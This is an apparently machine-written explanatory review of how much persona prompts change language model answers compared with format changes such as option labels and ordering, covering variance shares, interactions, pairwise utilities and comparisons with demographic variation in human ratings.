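# How large persona-prompt effects are compared with format effects in language model answers

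## Personas, formats and the size of an effect

A persona is a sentence or paragraph in a prompt that tells a language model who to be or describes the person it is answering. Researchers use personas to imitate survey respondents, to test models for bias, and to find out whether a model keeps the same preferences whatever character it plays. Answers change with the persona, but they also change when only the wording of the question or the labels on the answer options differ. Published estimates of how much of this variation is due to the persona differ widely. *Measure what Matters* (2025) reports 3.75%, while *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.3% in one experiment.

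The comparison matters to anyone who reads a model's answers as preferences. If a persona shifts the answers less than relabelling the options from 1–5 to A–E does, the shift is weak evidence that the persona comes with different preferences.

### Kinds of persona

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) wrote persona prompts for 20 imaginary people at four levels of detail. The shortest gives only an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." The second adds a name, age, race, gender and location. The third, about 60 words long, adds education, income, marital status, religion and politics, and the longest adds a biography of roughly 150 words. For comparison, Yao also ran the model with only the line "You are a helpful assistant." A chat model without a persona prompt still has the polite, helpful character its developers trained into it. This character, the Assistant persona,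 usually serves as the baseline.

Yao's teacher is an assigned persona, a role that the model is told to adopt. A user persona describes the person asking, as in "I am 27 years old. Should I see a doctor about this headache?" *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides the literature along this line into role-playing and personalisation. User personas can be much less explicit than the headache example. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of conveying one: a plain statement such as "I am" followed by a gender, a name typical of a group, and an earlier conversation in which the user never mentions the group. A shift in the answers also means something different with a user persona. When a model gives women and men different medical advice on questions where doctors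 have confirmed that gender is irrelevant, the natural reading is bias in how it treats people rather than the preferences of a character.

Personas also differ in the information they give. A demographic persona gives only group membership, as in "You are a 70-year-old Hispanic man." A researcher can state the group outright, imply it through a person's name, or present it as answers in an interview, and *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares such versions. A trait persona gives dispositions, symptoms, values or goals, as in "You lose things, interrupt people and put off dull tasks." Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used trait personas with low, moderate and high degrees of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), taken from the diagnostic criteria. Many prompts mix the two types, including the short biographies that Schwager, Hau and colleagues used in *The Unsampled Truth*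 (2026). One describes Antonia Crockett, who is 28, likes street photography and yoga, and procrastinates over her finances.

The size of a persona effect depends partly on whether the persona describes demographics or traits. A demographic persona leaves the model to guess how members of a group would answer, and real groups overlap on most questions. A trait persona may describe the behaviour that the question is about. In the extreme case, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) used a model to write a one-sentence description for every answer option of a survey question, each meant to push another model towards that option. We should expect such a description to change the answer a lot, but the change is little evidence of how the model would simulate a person described only by age and religion.

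### Format variation and noise

Format variation is any change in presentation meant to preserve the question's meaning. Schwager and colleagues varied four parts of the prompt. They paraphrased the persona and swapped the task instruction, so that one version introduces a psychological evaluation and another just asks how accurately a statement describes the respondent. They also reworded the questionnaire items, for example changing "Is talkative" to "Has a lot to say," and replaced the option symbols 1 to 5 with Roman numerals, capital or small letters, or the codes x1 to x5.

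Other studies change the order of the questions or the options. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* reports that question order alone can shift personality scores by a large amount. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests models with the same questionnaire in Lithuanian and English, and presents the same employee profile both as a structured list and as a paragraph. The form of the answer can also vary. It can be a single letter, a number or a paragraph of free text.

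The words "meant to" matter in that definition because a paraphrase can change the meaning. One paraphrase of Antonia Crockett turns her habit of putting off financial reviews into financial struggles and economic pressure, which arguably describes a different woman. Schwager and colleagues concede that nobody can verify equivalence exhaustively, but add that the paraphrases they wrote themselves were among the changes that affected answers least. Messing (2026) sets a stricter standard in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. He argues that switching the output format, or switching from a direct answer to step-by-step reasoning, may change what is being measured, so researchers should treat it as a separate factor unless a test shows otherwise.

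Control personas are paraphrases of one neutral role, used to measure how much rewording alone changes a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) used ten in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. Nine combine "average," "typical" or no adjective with "human being," "person" or "individual." The tenth, a world citizen, is less obviously the same role.

The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, which is called resampling noise. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word, but in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at that setting still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b. Those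 figures count any difference in the text, so the share of runs that reached a different decision may well be smaller.

A researcher who runs each prompt once will mistake some of the noise for an effect of the persona or the format. Nguyen and Ahmad estimated noise from the spread of results when they ran one fixed prompt ten times, with a different random seed each time, and estimated sensitivity to wording from the spread across 30 wordings of that prompt. They then added the two spreads and divided by the differences between models, which they wanted to study. A ratio above 1 means that noise and wording together exceed those differences. Schwager and colleagues avoided random draws by reading off the probability that the model gives to each option. Where draws are unavoidable, averaging over more runs shrinks resampling noise, but Messing points out that adding questions does not shrink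 the error from using a single wording.

### Main effects, interactions and variance shares

Suppose a researcher gives a model a questionnaire that scores willingness to take risks. The model answers it under two personas, A and B, and in two formats, one with numbered options and one with lettered options. Persona A scores 4 with numbered options and 6 with lettered options. Persona B scores 5 and 7, respectively.

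The levels of a factor are the personas or formats tested. A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes across the levels of the other factor. Persona A averages 5 and persona B averages 6, so the main effect of persona is 1 point. Format 1 averages 4.5 and format 2 averages 6.5, so the main effect of format is 2 points.

A variance share expresses an effect as a fraction of all the variation in the scores. The overall mean is 5.5, and the four scores lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points away from it. The squares of these distances add up to 5. Replacing each score with its persona's average puts all four values 0.5 points from the mean, and the squares add up to 1. With the format averages, all four values lie 1 point away, and the squares add up to 4. Persona's share is therefore 1/5, or 20%, and format's is 80%. Because the distances are squared, the format effect is twice the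 persona effect in points but four times as large as a share.

Next, the researcher replaces persona B with persona C, a professional gambler, who scores 10 without lettered options and 12 with them. Lettered options still add 2 points for each persona. But the persona averages are now 5 and 11, so the sum of squares is 36 for persona and 4 for format, and persona's share of the total rises to 90%.

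In a third version, persona B scores 7 with numbered options and 5 with lettered ones. Its average is still 6, so persona again accounts for 20% of the variation. Both formats now average 5.5, so the main effect of format is zero. The remaining 80% is interaction, meaning variation that arises because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Here, B is 3 points bolder than A with numbered options but 1 point more cautious with lettered ones.

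| Personas compared | Format 1 | Format 2 | Persona share | Format share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 5 | 6 and 7 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| A and C | 4 and 10 | 6 and 12 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| A and B, with the order reversing | 4 and 7 | 6 and 5 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The bottom row makes it hard to say what persona B prefers. A report of only the main effects would show no influence of format, even though format determines which of the two personas is bolder.

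Interaction can also be computed from a baseline, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which crosses format, persona and urgency. This method predicts a score by adding the change each factor produces alone to the baseline score, then subtracts that prediction from the actual score when all the changes are made together. In the bottom row, the baseline is 4, persona B alone adds 3, and lettered options alone add 2, which predicts 9. The actual score is 5, so the interaction is −4. *Compound Prompt Constraints* uses "main effect" to mean the effect of changing one factor alone from the baseline, whereas the term usually means a factor's effect averaged over the other factor's levels.

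Sizable interactions occur in real data. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the personality in the prompt accounted for about 31% of the variation in how much openness to experience the models showed in dialogue, the role (open chat or a retail conversation) for about 25%, and the interaction of the two for another 14%. Wording can also interact with personas. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether persona effects measured under one wording predict those under another. In all six models compared, estimates refitted to the new wording did better than the original estimates.

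### What a variance share describes

The first two rows of the table use the same model, with the same sensitivity to format, and differ only in the researcher's choice of a second persona. A variance share therefore reflects the chosen set of personas and formats as much as the model, so figures as far apart as 3.75% and 92.3% need not contradict each other.

This is an old point in genetics. *Diversity and its causes*, an account of Richard Lewontin's work, describes his objection to treating heritability as a measure of causes, because the shares of a trait's variation attributed to genes and to environment depend on which genotypes and environments occur in the population sampled. That mixture is a result of the population's history, whereas in a prompt experiment the researcher chooses it, often by picking five personas and five phrasings that seem reasonable. Schwager and colleagues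 acknowledge that the size of their effects depends on the variants they selected, and Messing gives the same warning about the prompts used in a pilot study.

The size of a prompt's effect also depends on the outcome measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original a model's ideas were and 4% of the variation in how many ideas it produced.

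A share also doesn't show the absolute size of an effect. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares simulated survey respondents from two models on a scale where the variance of the real human answers is 1. Gemini's answers had a variance of 0.872, of which the persona left 0.255 unexplained. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0.615 and 0.147. The persona therefore accounts for more variance with Gemini (about 0.62, against 0.47 for GPT-5-mini) but a smaller share of the total (roughly 71%, against 76%). GPT-5-mini has the larger share because its unexplained variance is about 42% lower than Gemini's, while its persona-driven variance is only about 24% lower. If both had been lower by the same proportion, the two models' shares would be equal despite GPT-5-mini's smaller overall variance.

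The size of an effect also depends on the denominator. *Measure what Matters* divides the persona's variance by all the variation, including a large residual, and calls the result a lower bound because the residual may include interactions between persona and scenario. Schwager and colleagues report shares of the total, but also an "artifact share", which is the format components divided by the sum of the format components and the persona component, leaving out interactions. For the bottom row of the table, this formula would give format 0% and persona 100%.

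Reporting an effect in its original units avoids part of this problem. Zhou and colleagues change one attribute of a persona, keep the question fixed, and record the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of answer A's probability to answer B's. An increase of one unit moves a model from choosing A 50% of the time to choosing it about 73% of the time. The measured change stays the same when the researcher adds other personas to the study, but it still applies only to one question in one wording.

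### From pairwise choices to utilities

Most studies of preference use choices between two options instead of scores. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a model two possible outcomes, for example that it receives a pet parrot or that AIs gain the legal right to own property, and ask which it would prefer. The model must reply with only "A" or "B". They present each pair in both orders, repeat the question, and count how often the model chooses each outcome.

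A statistical model then turns the counts into numbers. The Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, assumes that every outcome has a mean value μ and that each comparison adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The outcome with the higher value at that moment wins. The probability that x beats y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

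where Φ converts its argument into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal means the result is 50%. If x is one unit ahead and both standard deviations are 1, x wins about 76% of the time. Fitting the model means searching for the means and standard deviations whose predicted winning rates come closest to the observed ones. The fitted mean is the outcome's elicited utility. If a single set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, the preferences are coherent in the sense that they follow one ranking with some noise.

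Format affects this procedure indirectly, through the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option will choose x in one order and y in the other. The combined count is 50%, so the fit treats the two outcomes as equally good. Swapping the order thus keeps a position habit from favouring either outcome, but it also makes the habit look like indifference.

A researcher can compare personas by fitting a separate set of utilities to the answers given under each one, and can compare formats the same way. The raw numbers from two fits are not directly comparable, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive factor, doesn't change the predicted choices. The researcher can instead compare the ranking of the outcomes and their relative spacing. An exchange rate is the ratio of two elicited utilities, interpreted as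 how much of one outcome the model would give up for another. Adding a constant to both utilities changes their ratio, so an exchange rate is meaningful only once the researcher has chosen which outcome counts as zero.

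## How far format alone moves a model's answers

The first large measurements of format variation used questions with right answers, so format effects appear as changes in accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grammar to produce equivalent layouts of one prompt. For example, "Passage:" can become "PASSAGE -", the options can have letters or Roman numerals, and a line break can replace a space. The wording of the question and the worked examples stays the same.

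One study ran 53 tasks on Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 and measured the spread, meaning accuracy under the best layout minus accuracy under the worst. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, 76 points for Llama-2-13B, is an extreme. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. No layout was good for every model. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one layout, the other model led by at least 2 points under another layout about 14% of the time.

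The spread between the best and worst results tends to grow as researchers try more formats or personas, because it depends only on the two extremes. The spread across 100 personas is therefore not comparable with the spread across ten formats, even if both are in percentage points.

### Newer models and remedies

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of layout changes on 52 tasks, using eight newer open models with at most 9 billion parameters each. They also ran ten of the tasks on two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The table gives the average spread on those ten tasks, in percentage points.

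| Model | One format at a time | Majority vote over formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | not reported |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on single tasks. Asking each question in several formats and keeping the most common answer (majority voting) lowered the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. This method works with models that return only text.

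The other remedies need access to the model's probabilities or its weights. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy a lot but reduced the spread in only one of the eight small models. Averaging probabilities over formats reduced it in four, but lowered accuracy somewhat. Batch calibration worked best, significantly reducing the spread in six models. It estimates how strongly a prompt favours each answer across a whole batch of questions and subtracts that tendency. But it assumes that the right answers are roughly balanced, and its performance fell most when Seleznyov and colleagues made 90% of them the same. That would be a serious problem in persona research, because the method can't distinguish a persona who agrees with most statements from a prompt that favours the word "agree". Calibrating each persona separately would therefore remove part of the persona effect along with the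 format effect.

### How scoring inflates sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring rather than the model. For example, if the correct answer to a question is "50 years" and one prompt template leads the model to write "Fifty years", a common scoring rule based on word overlap gives the reply 0.5, because only one of the two words matches. If another template leads the model to write "50 years", the score rises to 1, and the researcher records a format effect even though both replies mean the same thing.

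A related problem arises with multiple-choice questions, which researchers often score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options (log-likelihood scoring) instead of reading its written reply. One of the 12 templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". If the letters A to D are compared at the first word of that reply, where the model is about to write "I", their ranking may have little to do with the option it would go on to name.

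To remove such errors, Hua and colleagues let the models write out their replies and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (They also report a range of 17 points with the judge model's scoring, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates.) For the older Llama-2-7B, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 1.8, so early studies probably overstated the format sensitivity of early models too.

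This is a strong argument about accuracy, but individual answers are still quite sensitive to format. A model's accuracy can stay level while its answers change, if the gains and losses cancel. Human annotators graded replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and for 73% of the questions the verdict was the same under all 12 templates. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. Individual answers matter to someone who wants to know what a model prefers, and for about a quarter of the questions the answer changed between right and wrong at least once. The templates always list the options in the same order, so the experiment doesn't measure order effects.

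It is also unclear which scoring rule is safer. For Gemma 2 9B, Seleznyov and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 16 points across formats when they matched the generated text exactly, but only 1.5 when they ranked the options by probability. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, however, probability ranking made the same model look unstable. The results probably differ because Seleznyov and colleagues put two solved examples in the matching format before each question, which shows the model how to format its reply. The multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* contain no examples.

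### Questions without a right answer

The readout, or method of turning a model's output into an answer, matters even more for opinions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose, even the most compliant model failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the propositions, and several GPT models almost never picked one. Most earlier studies had avoided this problem by forcing models to choose.

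Röttger and colleagues compared such forced choices with the stance that two models took in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. No proposition moved the other way, which suggests that at least one of the two formats pushes answers towards agreement or disagreement whatever the topic. GPT-3.5 also gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions across ten near-identical versions of the opening question, which varied in details such as asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion".

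These models are long obsolete, and a count of flipped answers doesn't show whether the shifts are large by human standards. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than that. Their formula for the effect multiplies each format's average by its share of the answers, which halves the difference when both formats have the same number of answers, so the true shifts were, if anything, larger.

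In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models rate pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They compared rating scales of four, five and six points, and separately compared prompts that cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, which amounts to assigning a persona. On three of the six cultural dimensions, the role had an effect of 0.29 to 0.37, which chance is unlikely to explain. By the same measure, scale length had an effect of 0.04 to 0.07 on those dimensions. A different measure showed an effect of 0.77 on one of the three, long- versus short-term orientation, when the model was asked to give its reasons before rating. So whether persona or format has the larger effect here depends on which format change is tested. Khan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o stopped ranking lives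 by country once the scale had a neutral midpoint, which is relevant to utilities elicited from models.

Among the format changes that researchers usually test, reordering the options seems to reduce the consistency of answers the most. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) scores four models on how consistent their answers remain when the prompt changes. Consistency was 0.91 after paraphrasing, 0.80 after relabeling the options, and 0.41 after reordering them. With reordered options, consistency was 0.33 on questions about beliefs and 0.49 on objective questions.

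Misread replies cannot explain much of this. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports order effects on opinion questions in all three of the open models it tests, even though only 30 replies to the closed questions broke the required format. The size of the effect varies widely. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the response scale moved the average survey answer of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 of the scale's length. The shift appeared for every demographic group the model simulated and was about as strong when fine-tuning replaced the persona prompt, so the cause is probably the underlying model. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters chose the "unknown" option less than 3 points more often when that option was moved out of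 first place.

The direction of an order effect can also depend on how the model is asked to give its answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests whether models give way to a user's opinion, finds mostly small order effects in recent models, with gpt-5-mini as the exception. When that model restated its answer openly, its answers shifted 15.8 points towards the option listed first. When it answered a yes/no question, they shifted 23.3 points towards the option listed last.

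*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that permuting the answer options is the only effective way to deal with option-order bias when researchers use a hosted model and see only its text. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step.

### Does sensitivity fall with capability?

Accuracy mostly becomes less sensitive to format as models grow, though not for every kind of change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) repeats the older view that instability does not vanish with scale, but it relies on studies from 2024 of models such as Llama-2-70B-chat. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest otherwise in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, a broader comparison of 50 open models. They masked different combinations of words in a question to estimate how much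 each group of words pushes the model towards the right answer. Then they made a trivial change to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and measured how much those contributions changed. The contributions changed less in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. But even where the final answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, so a stable answer may be less secure than it looks.

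Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, dispute that scale solves the problem. They altered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the largest drop in accuracy for each type of change, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt.

| Model | Typos and other word-level damage | Padding | Paraphrase |
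|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

Padding is the closest of these to a pure format change, and its effect is far smaller in the two commercial models. The harm that persists comes mainly from typos, split words and deleted words, which are closer to damaged input than to a different format. GPT-5's drop under paraphrase is an exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, so it may do better at its normal setting. Both commercial models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

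*Brittlebench* also reports that the alterations accounted for about half of the variation in correctness in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so they include resampling noise. The commercial models also vary less in absolute terms.

A model can show low sensitivity to prompt format because it fails under every format. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested three models on problems about electricity grids. GPT-3.5 Turbo was badly wrong in at least 90% of cases under every prompt, so the prompt made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, was the most sensitive to the prompt. However, some of the prompts added a solved example, so they differed in content as well as format.

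I expect the improvement to carry over only partly to preferences. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compares 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions and finds that instructions with higher average performance also vary less between versions, partly because scores near the maximum have little room to vary. A capable model's accuracy stays steady because it gets the right answer in most formats, but an opinion question has no right answer to keep its responses consistent.

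Format effects therefore have no single size to compare a persona effect against. A persona effect of 5 points would be larger than GPT-4.1's average spread on ten classification tasks, but far smaller than the effect of option order on gpt-5-mini's answers to yes/no questions. Researchers studying personas need to measure format effects on the same questions, with the same model and readout, as Schwager and colleagues did, rather than take a figure from another study.

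## What demographic variables explain in human ratings, and what prompting with them adds

A format change should not affect a model's answer, but a demographic persona sometimes should. A model that simulates Black and White Americans, for example, should rate a comment differently for each group only if the groups themselves do, and by the same amount. To judge the size of a persona effect, we therefore need to know how much people with different identities actually disagree.

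### How much identity explains among people

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated this for ten datasets in which several people (annotators) rated the same texts, mostly social media posts. Every dataset records some demographics, such as gender and age. A few also record attitudes, such as political leaning, or behaviour, such as which websites a person uses. Hu and Collier call all of these persona variables and fitted a regression of the form

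rating = constant + effect of the annotator's persona variables + effect of the text + remainder.

The text effect is a separate value for each text, so a post that everyone finds vile doesn't distort the estimates for the annotators. The table shows the variance shares for seven of the ten datasets, plus a survey question for comparison.

| What people rated or answered | Persona variables | Text | Remainder |
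|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments (Kumar and colleagues) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Social acceptability (Social-Chem-101) | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Irony of replies (EPIC) | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets (annWithAttitudes) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
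| Social acceptability (NLPositionality) | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Vote for US president, 2012 | 71.9% | none | 28.1% |

Persona variables account for less than 10% of the variation in nine of the ten rating datasets. This share is low partly because the total variation includes differences between texts, which no fact about an annotator could explain. But even when only disagreement about the same text is counted, persona variables never account for more than 15% of it.

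The regression could still understate the role of identity because it leaves out interactions between annotator and text. If women rated sexist comments as more toxic than men did, and other comments as less toxic, much of that difference would be left unexplained. Hu and Collier therefore call the regression a weak baseline.

The result for the presidential vote is very different. Hu and Collier attribute the 72% to polarisation, which has made American voting more predictable. The choice of variables probably matters too. The profile for this question includes political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so the 72% is not the share that age, race and gender alone explain.

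Some of the large variation that demographics leave unexplained evidently comes from people's lasting opinions, not just carelessness or mood. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same 49 survey questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. They measured how far each person's answers were from the average answer to each question, and about 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable across the two surveys. Of those 61 percentage points, 6 came from a general tendency to answer high or low, and 55 came from reactions to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but dislikes cilantro. These weren't toxicity ratings, so the exact split may differ there. Earlier survey research also found that people with identical demographics differ in their answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population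 Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement scores of around 0.5 among such people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What a model gains from the same variables

Hu and Collier next had language models predict individual annotators' ratings on a sample of 600 from each of four datasets, once from the text alone and once with the annotator's profile in the prompt. In EPIC, persona variables explain up to 9% of the variation in human ratings, but the models' predictions explained only 1 percentage point more of it on average when the prompt included those variables. GPT-4 rose from 3% to 5%, while GPT-3.5 fell from 4% to 3%. The 9% figure and the 1-point gain are not strictly comparable, because the regression was fitted to the human ratings and the models were not given them.

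Some of the gains elsewhere can't come from simulating individuals better. On annWithAttitudes, adding the profile raised the share of variation in ratings explained by Llama-2-70b's predictions from 17% to 40%, although persona variables explain only about 3% of the variation in that sample. This model had no training in following instructions, so the extra text may have helped it produce sensible ratings. On the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, the profile reduced the average error by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but the predictions explained slightly less of the variation than before. This suggests that the profile mostly corrected the general level of the predicted ratings rather than helping the models tell annotators apart.

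Profiles helped most where annotators disagreed often but only slightly, as when five people gave ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Where ratings ranged from 0 to 4, the models would have had to move much further from their default answer, and they rarely did so correctly.

Hu and Collier used the American National Election Studies, the survey behind the 72% figure, to test what happens when identity matters more. They combined 21 questions with two sets of persona variables, for 42 combinations. With one set, a regression explained between 22% of the variation in people's answers (on checking suspects' immigration status) and 66% (on the president's handling of the economy). The models' predictions were better where the regression explained more. The best model, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, an open model with 70 billion parameters, captured 81% of the variation that the regression explained. So where the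 regression explained half of the variation, the model's predictions explained roughly 40%, though the model had not seen any of those answers.

The 81% figure does not carry over to tasks like toxicity rating. In most of the rating datasets, the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, and in that range even the best models' predictions often explained none.

Hu and Collier also reordered and paraphrased the profiles. For the presidential vote, Llama-2-70b's predictions explained between 28% and 39% of the variation, depending on the version of the profile. Without a profile they explained none, because every respondent had the same prompt. The content of the profile therefore mattered more than its wording. On the toxicity data, the same model's predictions explained 1% of the variation without a profile and between 1% and 5% with one, so rewording the profile made about as much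 difference as adding it.

These models are old, but newer ones have produced broadly similar results. Ahn and colleagues examined predictions for 133 questions answered by about 1,700 people, again after subtracting the average answer to each question. The table shows how much of the remaining variation the predictions explained.

| Information about the person | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no information | 0.10% |
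| GPT-4.1, demographics | 2.19% |
| GPT-4.1, full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% |
| Regression on the full record, fitted to other people's answers | 9.00% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 with the full record. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the model's predictions, so a simulation can look accurate while hardly distinguishing between people. In a second dataset, the predictions recovered far more about individuals on policy questions than on others, which fits Hu and Collier's result that profiles help when they are relevant to the question.

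That relationship is less useful for choosing what to put in a profile. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available attributes on five tasks with five small open models. Agreement with humans generally peaked at one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them. The attributes that most influenced human ratings were not reliably the ones that helped the models. However, each task had only five to nine attributes, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between the two. On politeness, adding the annotator's race lowered Llama's agreement score from 0.349 to 0.252.

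### Variation among people and variation among model answers

Hu and Collier's finding that persona variables explain less than 10% of the variation concerns human annotators' ratings, though it is often misread as a claim about model answers. How much a persona changes a model's answers is a separate question, which requires an analysis of model outputs. For instance, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, explain up to 76% of the variation in anxiety scores produced by models playing invented people.

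The share of variance in human ratings that demographics explain can be used to work out how large a faithful persona effect should be. Suppose that two groups of equal size rate a comment on a five-point scale, that the variance of all their ratings is 1, and that group membership explains 4% of it. The group averages must then be 0.4 points apart, so a model that simulates both groups perfectly should shift its average by 0.4 points when the persona changes. If relabelling the options moves the average by 0.5 points, the format effect is larger than the persona effect, but the persona effect is still correct and the format effect is the error, because it should be zero.

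The same example shows why the share of variance explained is hard to compare between models and people. If the model draws its ratings from each group's real distribution, the persona explains 4% of the variation, the same share that group membership explains among people. If the model always returns the group average, the persona explains 100%, because nothing else varies. If it rounds that average to a whole number, it answers 3 for both groups and the persona effect disappears.

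Language models can come close to giving a single fixed answer to a survey question. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* reports that Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of the probability on one option in 88% of cases. A high persona share from such a model may mostly reflect the lack of other variation in its answers.

Measuring both effects in units of human variance avoids this problem. The earlier figures from *Answering the persona, not the person* (about 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini) are in those units. The profiles came from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and explained only 0.19 of the variance in those people's own answers to 15 attitude questions. The models' answers changed with the persona, but they made people with the same profile look far more alike than they are.

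The exaggeration can be much greater on single questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation in human answers and up to 67% in models' answers. A large persona effect therefore does not prove that a model has captured what a group thinks.

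*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compares the two kinds of effect group by group, using 23 open models. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the average of all annotators, and how far naming the group in the prompt moved the ratings of the models trained to follow instructions. The five-point scale runs from 0 to 1, so one step is 0.25.

| Task and group | Difference among people | Shift in models |
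|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the whole group did, so prompting the models to rate as women should hardly have changed their ratings. Instead, it made them rate text as more offensive. Prompting them to rate as Black annotators shifted their ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far, and prompting them to rate as Asian annotators shifted their politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

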